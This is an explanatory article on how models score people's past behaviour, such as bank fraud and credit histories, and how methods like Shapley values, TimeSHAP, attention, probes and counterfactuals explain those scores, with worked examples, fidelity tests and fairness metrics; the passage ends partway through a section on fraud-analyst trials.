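# Explaining automated decisions based on sequences of past behaviour

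## How a record of behaviour becomes a score, and what an explanation of it says

Organisations increasingly make decisions about people by scoring their past behaviour. A bank runs a customer's logins and payments through a model before releasing a transfer. A credit bureau turns years of repayments into one number, and some schools flag students whose clicks in an online course resemble those of earlier students who failed. The input is always an event sequence, which is a record of a person's actions in time order, with details such as the type, amount, place and time of each. A model turns the sequence into a score, usually a probability, and a rule turns the score into a decision.

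These models often contain millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell why a model made a decision by looking at them. Researchers have therefore developed methods that explain a decision after it is made. An explanation may list the events that raised the score most, or describe a change that would have reversed the decision. Customers want explanations so they can contest a refusal, fraud analysts so they can decide whether to overrule the model, and regulators so they can check for discrimination. All of them need the explanation to match what the model computed, but this is hard to verify.

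### From events to a decision

In an invented example, somebody enrols a new phone for a bank's app one evening, logs in from it a few minutes later and orders a large transfer. A thief with a stolen password might do this, but so might a customer who has bought a new phone and is about to pay for a car.

The traditional way to score such an account is to summarise it in a table, with columns such as logins this week, total spent this month and days since the last change of settings. *ID2Pattern* (2026), a paper on scoring transactions for risk, compares a tree-based model of this kind, which uses the current event and aggregate statistics of its history, with models that take in the events themselves. A table is easy to explain column by column, but it can lose the order of events. For example, "one enrolment and one large transfer this week" is the same entry whichever came first.

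*EventGPT* (Burakov, 2026) describes the alternative in detail for a model trained on the public, anonymised records of about 100,000 bank clients. Each event becomes a sequence of tokens, about eight on average, that encode its name, its details and the time since the previous event. Amounts are sorted into 21 bins and time gaps into 141. A small network combines each event's tokens into a vector, a list of 384 numbers. A larger network then processes the event vectors in time order and computes another vector, the hidden state, after each one. The last hidden state serves as the client's embedding, a list of numbers that compresses the whole history. Burakov also adds an artificial "now" event to the end of every history, so that two clients with identical records get different embeddings if one has been inactive for longer.

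A much simpler model, a logistic regression, turns the embedding into a score. It multiplies each number in the embedding $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. Burakov reuses the stored embeddings for ten questions, such as whether a client will take up a product or stop making transactions, and fits separate weights for each. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026), from the bank Revolut, reports strong results from a similar arrangement on tasks that include credit scoring and fraud detection.

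Sequence models do not always predict better than hand-built features. In predicting product purchases, Burakov's embeddings ranked a random buyer above a random non-buyer 78.7% of the time, compared with 80.8% for 114 hand-built features. Combining the two worked better than using the features alone.

The last step compares the score with a threshold. Suppose a transfer from the invented account scores 0.85, and the bank holds every transfer that scores above 0.50. The bank holds this one and phones the customer. If the threshold were 0.90, the transfer would go through with the same score. Even a perfect explanation of the score therefore leaves out part of the reason for the decision.

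### How the past enters the score

Two families of network do most of this work. A recurrent network goes through the events one at a time and carries a hidden state forward. After event $t$ it computes

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the new event, $h_{t-1}$ is the state left by everything before it, and $g$ is a learned function. Common versions contain gates, learned settings that control how much of the old state survives each step. By the time the transfer arrives, whatever the network has kept about the new phone sits inside $h_{t-1}$, mixed with everything else.

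A transformer keeps the events available separately. For each event it computes a relevance score $s_j$ for every event in the history up to that point, converts those scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the event vectors $v_j$:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad \text{result} = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

It repeats this over several layers. The enrolment can thus feed directly into the calculation at the transfer, however many logins come between them. Attention alone does not take order into account, so designers must add information about position. Burakov derives position from the logarithm of elapsed time, which makes the difference between a minute and an hour count about as much as the difference between a day and a month.

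In both designs the score depends on the entire history, and an explanation that covers only the latest record can go badly wrong. Suppose the bank re-scores the invented account with some of its events taken out, and gets these results:

| Events in the history | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither enrolment nor transfer | 0.05 |
| Enrolment only (E) | 0.10 |
| Transfer only (T) | 0.20 |
| Enrolment, then transfer | 0.85 |

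An explanation method built for single records would hold the past fixed and vary only the transfer. The score would rise from 0.10 to 0.85, and the method would attribute the whole 0.75 difference to the transfer and leave out the enrolment. Yet without the enrolment, the account scores 0.20 and the bank releases the money. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) found that the latest event accounted for less than half of the score on average in a working fraud detector.

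### Four kinds of explanation

Methods that do cover the whole history produce quite different kinds of explanation, and a person has to know which question an explanation answers before judging whether it is good.

| Kind | What it consists of | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A share of the score for each event, or for each detail of an event | How much did this part of the history add to the score? |
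| Attention weights | The weights with which the network averaged the event vectors | How did the network mix the events at this step? |
| Probe | A small model trained to predict a property, such as age, from the embedding | Does the embedding contain this information? |
| Counterfactual explanation | A slightly altered history that leads to a different decision | What would have had to be different? |

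### Dividing a score with Shapley values

Feature attribution needs a rule for sharing credit between events that work together. The most widely used rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team. The procedure adds the inputs to the calculation one at a time, records how much each one changes the score as it arrives, and averages over every possible order of arrival. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) gives the Shapley value of input $i$ in this form:

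$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{r}\left[v(B_i^r\cup\{i\})-v(B_i^r)\right]$$

Here $M$ is the number of inputs, $r$ runs over all $M!$ orders, $B_i^r$ is the set of inputs that arrive before $i$ in order $r$, and $v$ is the score when only the listed inputs are present. Many orders put the same set $S$ in front of $i$. Grouping them gives the version that appears in most textbooks:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

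where $N$ is the set of all inputs. For the invented account there are only two orders to work through.

| Order of adding | E adds | T adds |
|---|---|---|
| E, then T | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 | 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 |
| T, then E | 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65 | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The enrolment gets 0.35 and the transfer 0.45. These add up to 0.80, the difference between the starting score of 0.05 and the final score of 0.85. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this property local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that have this property, give an absent input zero, and never lower an input's share when a change in the model makes that input contribute more.

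The trouble is the cost. Two events give four combinations to score, twenty give more than a million, and a customer may have hundreds. Lundberg and Lee's answer, KernelSHAP, scores only a sample. It draws random on-off patterns over the inputs, masks whatever is "off" by replacing it with neutral values, and asks the model for a score each time. Then it fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the score from the pattern, and the fitted coefficients estimate the Shapley values. A pattern with $k$ of $M$ inputs switched on gets the weight

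$$\pi(k)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

With ten events, a pattern containing one event has a weight of 0.1, and a pattern containing five has a weight of about 0.0014. The closer a pattern is to containing only one event, or all but one, the more weight the regression gives it. The weight is infinite for the empty and full histories, so the fit must match those two scores exactly.

The invented account is small enough to check by hand. The enrolment alone adds 0.05 and the transfer alone adds 0.15, but their coefficients must sum to 0.80. Least squares splits the remaining 0.60 equally between them, which again gives 0.35 and 0.45.

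### Integrated gradients

KernelSHAP only requires submitting inputs and collecting scores. Someone with access to the network can use its gradients, the rates at which the score changes as each input changes. Taking the gradient only at the actual input does not work well, as *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows with a small example. A function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the input gets no credit, although it is responsible for the entire rise. The same problem occurs when a fraud score has levelled off near its maximum.

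Their remedy, integrated gradients, moves the input in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to its actual value $x$ and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x'+\alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's score and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered. The results add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property the paper calls completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral. An enrolment cannot be partly present, so for event sequences the path usually runs through the event vectors, and the points along it do not correspond to any event that could occur.

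Integrated gradients and Shapley values sometimes agree. Let $e$ (the enrolment) and $t$ (the transfer) run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and suppose the score is $0.05+0.05e+0.15t+0.60et$, which reproduces all four scores of the invented account. Integrated gradients then gives the enrolment $\int_0^1(0.05+0.60\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.35$ and the transfer 0.45, the same as before. Scores from real networks vary in more complicated ways, and the two methods can disagree. If the score is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley values give each half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

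### What the baseline decides

Both methods compare the actual history with a version that lacks some event or detail, and someone has to choose the neutral values that replace it. These values are called the baseline input. They might be zeros, the average event in the training data, or events drawn from other customers.

The choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of events in an explanation. Suppose the bank replaces the large transfer with a routine small payment instead of removing it. The model might then score the enrolment followed by the small payment at 0.30, not 0.10. With the other three scores unchanged, the enrolment's share becomes (0.25 + 0.65)/2 = 0.45 and the transfer's becomes (0.15 + 0.55)/2 = 0.35. The enrolment now ranks first, although the model, the account and the total are the same.

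Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between methods to hidden choices of this sort. One that matters particularly for histories is whether to fill the gaps with values drawn without regard to the remaining events, or only with values that usually accompany them. The two give the same Shapley values only when the inputs are independent, and customers' events rarely are. In a banking app, for example, a transfer nearly always follows a login. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and want researchers to publish their assumptions along with the numbers. They also warn against treating attributions as causal effects. The 0.35 for the enrolment describes the model's arithmetic and doesn't show whether new phones lead to fraud.

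### What one number per event leaves out

Suppose the bank scores the same two events in reverse order, with the transfer before the enrolment, and the result is only 0.25. The model depends heavily on order, as it should, because a thief needs access before moving money.

The attribution does not show this. The "orders" in the Shapley formula are the orders in which the analyst switches events on, while each event keeps its place in time, so the 0.25 never enters the calculation. A cruder model that scored 0.85 whichever event came first would produce the same 0.35 and 0.45, so an analyst with only those two numbers could not tell the models apart.

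Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *OrdShap*, address this by shuffling the events as well as masking them. Their method gives each event one number for its presence, averaged over all positions, and another for how its contribution changes as it moves later. If each event of the invented account scores the same alone wherever it stands, the numbers come out as follows:

| | Enrolment | Transfer |
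|---|---|---|
| Share when the enrolment comes first | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Share when the transfer comes first | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Average over both orders | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Change for each place later | −0.30 | +0.30 |

The last row shows the missing effect of timing. The enrolment raises the score more when it comes early, and the transfer raises it more when it comes late. Hill and colleagues found a similar effect in a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will stay three days or longer. For one patient, KernelSHAP gave high importance to a routine bedside glucose test. The shuffled scores indicated that the test mattered mainly because it came late in the record.

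Shuffling has its own drawbacks. The number of possible orders grows even faster than the number of subsets, so the method has to sample both. Some shuffled histories are also impossible, such as one with a transfer from a phone not yet enrolled, and it is unclear how much anyone can learn from a model's score on an impossible history.

### Attention weights, probes and counterfactuals

Attention weights are a convenient candidate for an explanation because the network already computes them, but they may not show which inputs determined a prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested them on recurrent networks for text with an attention layer on top. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste", but very different weights, constructed for the test and emphasising "was", gave practically the same prediction. Part of the reason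 may be that a recurrent network has already blended neighbouring words by the time it applies attention, so a weight on one position is not a weight on one word. The paper's results on film reviews are consistent with this, since the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37 with the recurrent network and about 0.65 with a simpler one that processed each word separately.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a model's output depends on what one means by an explanation. They also found that the constructed attention weights did badly on a simple diagnostic test. The question probably has to be settled separately for each model. *CVTA* (2026), a paper on forecasting from irregular measurements, reports that removing the three variables that received the most attention consistently made the forecasts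 worse, which is evidence that attention reflected what that model used.

Researchers use a probe to study the embedding rather than any single decision. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an original model that maps an input $x$ to a prediction and produces an internal representation $f_l(x)$ on the way. The researcher freezes that model and trains a second, usually simple model $g$ to predict some property $z$ from $f_l(x)$. If $g$ can predict customers' ages from their embeddings, the embeddings contain information about age, but the fraud score may not rely on it.

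Counterfactual explanations leave the inside of the model alone. In the example of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because the applicant earned £30,000 a year, and that it would have agreed at £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. Software finds a counterfactual by searching for an altered input $x'$ that does well on two goals at once. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026) describes the search as minimising a weighted sum, roughly

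$$\lambda\cdot\text{(penalty if the decision stays the same)}+\text{distance}(x,x')$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The invented account has at least three counterfactuals below the threshold of 0.50: no enrolment (0.20), no transfer (0.10), and the same events in reverse (0.25). The reversed history reveals the very dependence on order that the Shapley values missed. But if the transfer came from the new phone, no customer could have followed that advice.

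Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints*, illustrate the problem with a letting agency that wants to know how a failing rental application could have succeeded. Of five candidate histories, one puts a manual check before the automatic check that must precede it, and two mix phone calls with texts or emails, which the agency's rules forbid, so only two are usable. They write such rules in a formal logic and search only among histories that obey them.

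### Fidelity and plausibility

An explanation can convince everybody who reads it and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and fidelity, which most researchers call faithfulness, is how well it matches what the model relied on. Suppose the bank tells the account holder that a large transfer from a new phone triggered the block. Any fraud analyst would find that convincing. But if the score had risen mostly because of the account holder's age, the explanation would be highly plausible and have almost no fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that this combination is the worst case because people act on the explanation. Their example is a judge who reads an explanation alongside a prediction of reoffending.

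They also argue that human judgement cannot measure fidelity, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need it. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of fidelity. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though every explanation was fabricated.

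Researchers therefore test explanations against the model instead. Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026), for instance, mask the events with the highest attributions and check whether the predicted probability falls, in *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution*. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that each such test is a proxy with its own assumptions, that conclusions vary between tasks and models, and that measuring fidelity remains an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed asking how much fidelity a method has, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it has fidelity or lacks it.

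### Equal treatment of groups

Checking whether a system treats groups alike requires comparing its outcomes across a protected attribute, a property such as sex, age or ethnicity on which the law restricts unequal treatment. An explanation of one person's score, even an accurate one, does not provide that comparison.

The false positive rate is the share of innocent or creditworthy people whom the system wrongly flags. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of definitions, writes equality of this rate between groups $a$ and $a'$ as

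$$P[D=1\mid Y=0,A=a]=P[D=1\mid Y=0,A=a']$$

where $D=1$ means that the system flags the person, $Y=0$ that the person is in fact innocent or creditworthy, and $A$ is the group. A stricter standard, equalized odds, also requires the system to catch the same share of real cases in each group. In the worked example in *Fairness Metrics* (2020), false positive rates of 0.2 and 0.4 are enough to fail it. Equal approval rates are a simpler demand: the same share of each group gets a yes, whatever its members would have gone on to do.

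A system can satisfy one measure and fail the other. Take a lender with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 900 | 600 |
| Would repay, but refused | 90 | 60 |
| **False positive rate** | **10%** | **10%** |
| Would default | 100 | 400 |
| Would default, and refused | 80 | 320 |
| Approved in total | 830 | 620 |
| **Approval rate** | **83%** | **62%** |

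Creditworthy applicants are equally likely to be refused in either group, and the lender refuses 80% of future defaulters in both. The approval rates still differ by 21 percentage points because the groups differ in how many members would repay. The lender could relax the threshold for group B until it approved 83% of applicants, as in the other group. But some of the newly approved applicants would be creditworthy, so group B's false positive rate would drop below 10% and no longer match the other group's.

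An auditor can calculate approval rates from a list of decisions alone, but calculating false positive rates also requires knowing whether the people the system turned down would have repaid. A lender seldom learns this, because an applicant who was refused a loan never had the chance to repay it.

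## A bank's account-takeover detector explained event by event

Account takeover is a form of identity theft in which a criminal gains access to somebody's bank account and sends money from it. Bento and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud-prevention company Feedzai, developed TimeSHAP in 2021 to explain a model that detects account takeovers. TimeSHAP extends KernelSHAP, the sampling method for estimating Shapley values, from single records to whole histories. Researchers have since built new methods on TimeSHAP and compared others against it.

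The bank's data held about 20 million events. Around 70% were logins, 20% were transactions and 10% were enrolments, which are account changes such as adding a device or setting a new password. Each event also included details of the location and the client, including the client's age. The model is a GRU, a common type of gated recurrent network, and it scores only the transactions. On held-out test data, it caught 79.9% of frauds at a false positive rate of 0.89%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 890 of every 100,000 legitimate transactions.

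### Why TimeSHAP masks the whole history

KernelSHAP masks parts of a single record, but a recurrent network's score also depends on the hidden state it carries forward. Bento and colleagues considered three ways to deal with this.

The simplest way to explain the detector's decision is to freeze its hidden state and mask only the details of the latest event. Other researchers had done this for a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. This method leaves past events out of the explanation.

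Another option is to treat the hidden state as one more input and mask it as a block. This gives all the past events a single combined share of the score. If an account has 286 events, an analyst can't tell from that share which of the earlier 285 to look at.

TimeSHAP instead masks events or details anywhere in the history and reruns the network from the beginning, so the hidden state changes too. This takes more computing but requires only submitting histories and collecting scores. That suited Feedzai, which sometimes had no other access to a client's model.

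### Masking events, details and single cells

TimeSHAP treats a history as a grid $X$ with a row for each of $d$ details and a column for each of $l$ events. A second grid of the same size, $B$, holds the baseline input, which consists of each detail's average value in the training data. Here is a small invented history:

| | Enrolment | Login | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
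| Client's age | 71 | 71 | 71 |

Suppose the average amount is 60 and the average age is 46. To mask the transfer, TimeSHAP replaces the last column with 60 and 46. To mask age, it replaces every value in the bottom row with 46. To mask only the amount of the transfer, it changes the 5,000 to 60.

A list $z$ of ones and zeros records what stays and what goes, and $D_z$ is the matrix with that list on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The altered histories for events and for details are

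$$h^{e}(z)=XD_z+B(I-D_z), \qquad h^{f}(z)=D_zX+(I-D_z)B$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying by $D_z$ on the right switches columns on and off, and multiplying on the left does the same to rows. For single cells, $Z$ is a whole grid of ones and zeros:

$$h^{c}(Z)=X\odot Z+B\odot(J-Z)$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying cell by cell, and $J$ is a grid of ones. The rest is ordinary KernelSHAP.

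### Pruning the older events

The median history that the model flagged had 138.5 events, which gives around $2^{139}$ combinations to score. Bento and colleagues could afford to sample 32,000 of them, or about $10^{-36}$ per cent. Their solution is to merge older events that together hardly affect the score. The procedure works back from the end of the history:

1. Split the history into a recent block, at first only the latest event, and an older block containing the rest.
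2. Score the four possible combinations: both blocks, either one alone, and neither.
3. Calculate the older block's exact Shapley value.
4. If its size is below a chosen tolerance, stop and treat the older block as a single input from then on.
5. Otherwise move one more event into the recent block and repeat.

With only two blocks, the Shapley value in step 3 is an average of two differences:

$$w_{\text{old}}=\tfrac12\left[f(\text{old})-f(\text{neither})\right]+\tfrac12\left[f(\text{both})-f(\text{recent})\right]$$

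Suppose the four scores are 0.05 with neither block, 0.06 with the older block alone, 0.80 with the recent block alone and 0.82 with both. Adding the older block raises the score by 0.01 without the recent block and by 0.02 with it, so the older block's value is the average, 0.015. This is below 0.025, the tolerance that Bento and colleagues chose, so the pruning stops there.

They tested several tolerances on 1,000 randomly chosen histories that the model had flagged. In the table, "exact" is the share of histories short enough (about 15 inputs or fewer) for TimeSHAP to score every combination of inputs. The last column is the relative standard deviation, which is an attribution's standard deviation over ten runs divided by its mean.

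| Tolerance | Median inputs | Mean inputs | Exact | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 138.5 | 182.1 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
| 0.005 | 33 | 69.0 | 27.3% | 1.19 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 50.0 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 32.9 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 19.7 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

A higher tolerance makes the numbers steadier but hides more of the past in one block. The stopping rule also has a weakness, because it uses only the older block's total. If one old event raises the score by 0.20 and another lowers it by about as much, the two can cancel out, and TimeSHAP will merge them as though neither mattered.

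Explaining single cells requires even more merging. TimeSHAP finds the events and details whose attributions exceed a second threshold, here 0.1, and keeps the cells where they cross as separate inputs. It merges the remaining cells of each important event into one input, and does the same for the remaining cells of each important detail, the pruned past, and everything else. Bento and colleagues give the example of a grid with 60 events and 10 details. Two events and three details pass the threshold, so 600 cells shrink to 6 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 13 inputs.

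### What the fraud model relied on

Across the flagged histories, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average and the earlier events together for 59%. The average attribution was 0.28 for the latest event and between 0.03 and 0.13 for each of the four before it. The average was close to zero for events further back, but events up to about 20 steps back had high attributions in a fair number of histories.

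Individual cases differ a lot from this average. In one flagged history, sequence A in the paper, the transaction under review contributed 0.36 to a score of 0.57. Its unusually high amount, one cell among more than 2,000, contributed 0.21 alone. The internet address belonged to a cloud hosting company, which fraud specialists consider suspicious.

Sequence B had 286 events and a score of 0.84. TimeSHAP kept the latest nine events separate and merged the other 277. These were the attributions of the last five:

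| Position | Event | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Four before the latest | Enrolment | 0.48 |
| Three before | Login | 0.049 |
| Two before | Transaction | 0.089 |
| One before | Transaction | 0.24 |
| Latest | Transaction | 0.001 |

Somebody had changed the account's settings, logged in and started making payments, a pattern fraud analysts know from many stolen accounts. The enrolment also came from a place the client had not used before. The events before the latest payment were enough to produce a high score, and the payment itself added almost nothing to it. An analyst who examined only that payment would probably have found little wrong with it.

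The attributions don't show that the model learned the pattern as a sequence. To test that, someone would have to reorder the events, as Hill and colleagues do, and see whether the score falls when the enrolment comes after the payments.

### The age finding

Averaged over the flagged histories, the client's age had an attribution of 0.090, almost the same as the type of event (0.092) and well below the type of transaction (0.29). Age was also among the leading details in both sequences A and B. Bento and colleagues considered this partly reasonable, because older people are more often victims of fraud, but it also suggested possible discrimination. A later bias audit found a higher false positive rate among older clients, but Bento and colleagues don't report how much higher.

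An indicator can be accurate on average and still have this effect. Suppose two innocent clients make the same payment, and each scores 0.45 before age is counted. If age adds 0.09 for the older client and nothing for the younger one, a threshold of 0.50 stops only the older client's payment.

The attribution could not have replaced the audit because it covered only flagged histories and did not separate innocent clients from defrauded ones, which is necessary to calculate a false positive rate. A low attribution to age would not have ruled out age bias either, since a model can infer age from other details. The attribution was useful because it gave the auditors a reason to compare age groups.

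### Problems with the baseline, the variance and the evidence

Masking with averages creates histories that no client could have. In the small grid above, masking the transfer makes a client 71 years old at the login and 46 at the transfer. Categories are worse, since a login and an enrolment have no average. *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues, 2026) follows TimeSHAP's approach for business process records, using the mean for numbers and the most common value for categories. Under that rule, every masked event in the bank's data would become a login. Masking a login would then change very little, and if Bento and colleagues did something similar, this may partly explain why logins received so little credit.

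The most important single cell in sequence B, at 0.274, was the transaction type of the enrolment, even though that field is empty for anything but a transaction. Presumably the empty field mattered because it marked the event as something other than a payment. Masking fills the field with a value that no real enrolment has, so some of the 0.274 may come from giving the model an impossible event.

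Experiments on time series suggest that the choice of baseline often has a fairly small effect. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) found mostly small differences between zeros and averages. Filling the gaps with random training examples gave slightly better results but took far more computing. In *GroupSegment-SHAP*, Kim and Park (2026) took one test case from each of four datasets and changed the examples used for the baseline ten times. TimeSHAP's attributions were steadier on some datasets than on others. *ShapeX* (2025) identifies a different problem, the abrupt jumps that zeros and averages create where a masked stretch meets an unmasked one, and proposes a linear replacement to avoid them. The results of all three papers may not carry over to customer records, because an average sensor reading is a possible reading, but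 an average of logins and enrolments may not be a possible event.

Variance also remains high. A relative standard deviation of 0.98 means that an attribution typically varies between runs by about as much as its average. The figure probably overstates the variation for the top events, because dividing by a mean close to zero inflates the ratio. Histories short enough for exact calculation should give the same answer every time, so the variation should come from the longer ones. A bank could repeat the calculation and report the spread, though this would take more computing.

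Pruning depends on old events being unimportant. Bento and colleagues justify this partly on the grounds that recurrent networks seldom retain information from the distant past. *TempShap* (2026), which explains forecasting models, found no consistent relationship between recency and importance across network designs. The bank's flagged histories did depend mostly on recent events, so this finding doesn't show that pruning failed there, but anyone using pruning on a transformer should check the assumption again.

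There is little evidence for the fidelity of TimeSHAP's explanations. Bento and colleagues rely mainly on fraud specialists, who recognised the events and details with high attributions as typical signs of account takeover. Their agreement shows only that the explanations are plausible. Bento and colleagues also report that two details had attributions of exactly zero, and that both had the same value in every history. This helped the developers find useless inputs, but it barely tests fidelity, because the average of a detail that never varies equals its actual value, so masking it changes nothing.

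Kim and Park did test fidelity, by masking the cells with the highest attributions and measuring how much worse the model's predictions became. They used recordings of people's movements, heart traces, readings from an electricity transformer and share prices. On all four datasets, TimeSHAP did better than KernelSHAP applied to separate cells, but it never ranked higher than third among six methods. The comparison put TimeSHAP at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Kim and Park used only its event-level attributions and spread each one evenly over the cells of that event.

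### Grouping events into segments

Several of the methods that did better than TimeSHAP give one attribution to a stretch of history instead of one to each event. This reduces the number of combinations and keeps together events that mean little on their own. Kim and Park's method also groups details that tend to vary together. In artificial data with planted patterns, the overlap between the cells it highlighted and the planted ones averaged 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.08 for TimeSHAP. Kim and Park acknowledge that this test may have favoured their method, because they planted the patterns in the same kind of block that it looks for. In the electricity task, with the largest number of samples they tried, their method took about half a second per case and TimeSHAP took two seconds.

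Sahatova and colleagues object that cutting up a history as if it were a sensor recording can split a meaningful stage of a process in two. They use the structure of the process to place the cuts. Their method counts how often each activity directly follows each other activity in past cases, and converts the counts into probabilities. A step from activity $a$ to activity $b$ with probability $T[a,b]$ has the cost

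$$c(a,b)=-\log T[a,b]$$

A step that happens 90% of the time gets a score of about 0.1, and one that happens 5% of the time gets about 3. Steps that never occurred in past cases get a fixed score. An algorithm then chooses the cuts that minimise the total score within segments plus a penalty $\beta$ for every cut. Cutting at a step removes its score from the total, so the cuts fall at the unusual steps, where one stage of the process probably ends and another begins. KernelSHAP then treats each segment as one input and uses the same kind of baseline as TimeSHAP.

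They tried this on loan applications at a financial institution, where a recurrent network predicted from the first 30 events whether an application would be accepted or cancelled. The segments averaged about three events each. Segments in which the institution kept creating new offers pushed the prediction towards cancellation, and the last offer often had the strongest effect. Scoring each event separately would have spread this pattern across many scores.

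To measure fidelity, they masked either the 40% of each history ranked most important or the parts ranked unimportant, and recorded the relative change in the prediction. If the explanation is good, the prediction changes a lot in the first case and little in the second.

| Loan applications | Important parts masked | Unimportant parts masked |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cancelled, one value per event | 0.832 | 0.005 |
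| Predicted cancelled, one value per segment | 0.769 | 0.008 |
| Predicted accepted, one value per event | 0.909 | 0.525 |
| Predicted accepted, one value per segment | 1.278 | 0.233 |

Sahatova and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that event-level values have slightly more fidelity and segments are easier to understand. Event-level values did better for predicted cancellations, but segments did better on both measures for predicted acceptances. Neither version is clearly better, because the figures for acceptances varied widely between cases and scores close to zero exaggerate relative changes.

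This kind of grouping would probably not help much with the bank's histories. Sahatova and colleagues found little benefit when a process has few distinct activities, and the bank's data has three broad types of event. The method also works poorly with too many activities. In a Dutch municipality's records, with 283 activities, the segments shrank to about two events each, and practically every case had its own pattern.

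Segments of equal length may be good enough. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* compared eight ways to divide a series and found that equal lengths did at least as well as the others. The number of segments mattered more than the method of choosing them. Kim and Park's results slightly favour their data-driven cuts. In the electricity task, replacing these with the same number of fixed cuts lowered the fidelity score from 25.9 to 23.3. In sequence B, any grouping that put the enrolment, login and payments together would show the takeover as one episode, but it would hide how little the login contributed.

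### Whether explanations help fraud analysts

Bento and colleagues expected fraud analysts to use explanations when deciding whether to follow or overrule the model. Two trials at an online retailer tested this use, though with simpler explanations than TimeSHAP's. The retailer's model, a large collection of decision trees, approved payments with low risk scores and rejected those with high ones. Analysts reviewed the payments in between.

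In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional analysts review 200 payments with only the transaction data, then 200 with the model's score as well, and then 300 for each of three explanation methods. The methods were a version of SHAP for decision trees; TreeInterpreter, which also uses the structure of the trees; and LIME, which fits a simple model to scores from slightly altered inputs. Each explanation listed the six details with the largest attributions, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

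The three methods often chose different details for the same payment. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their choices, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. LIME used 34 of the 111 available details and listed the same one for almost 90% of payments. The analysts liked LIME least, probably because its explanations varied so little.

Analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they saw only the data. The score made them faster but reduced their accuracy from 62% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve, since half of the payments in the trial were fraudulent. With explanations, accuracy was between 57% and 60%, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

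In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the trial with the same three analysts and tried to make it more realistic. They restored the actual share of fraud, 15%, and let analysts escalate doubtful payments to a senior colleague, as they do at work. They used 500 payments for each condition and added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing details at random and the other listing obviously irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of payment.

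They also replaced accuracy with the share of possible revenue that mistakes cost the retailer. A legitimate sale counts as four times its value, because satisfied customers return. Missing a fraud costs three times the value of the payment, and blocking an honest customer costs 0.8 times the value:

$$\text{share lost}=\frac{3\times\text{value of missed frauds}+0.8\times\text{value of blocked honest payments}}{4\times\text{value of all honest payments}}$$

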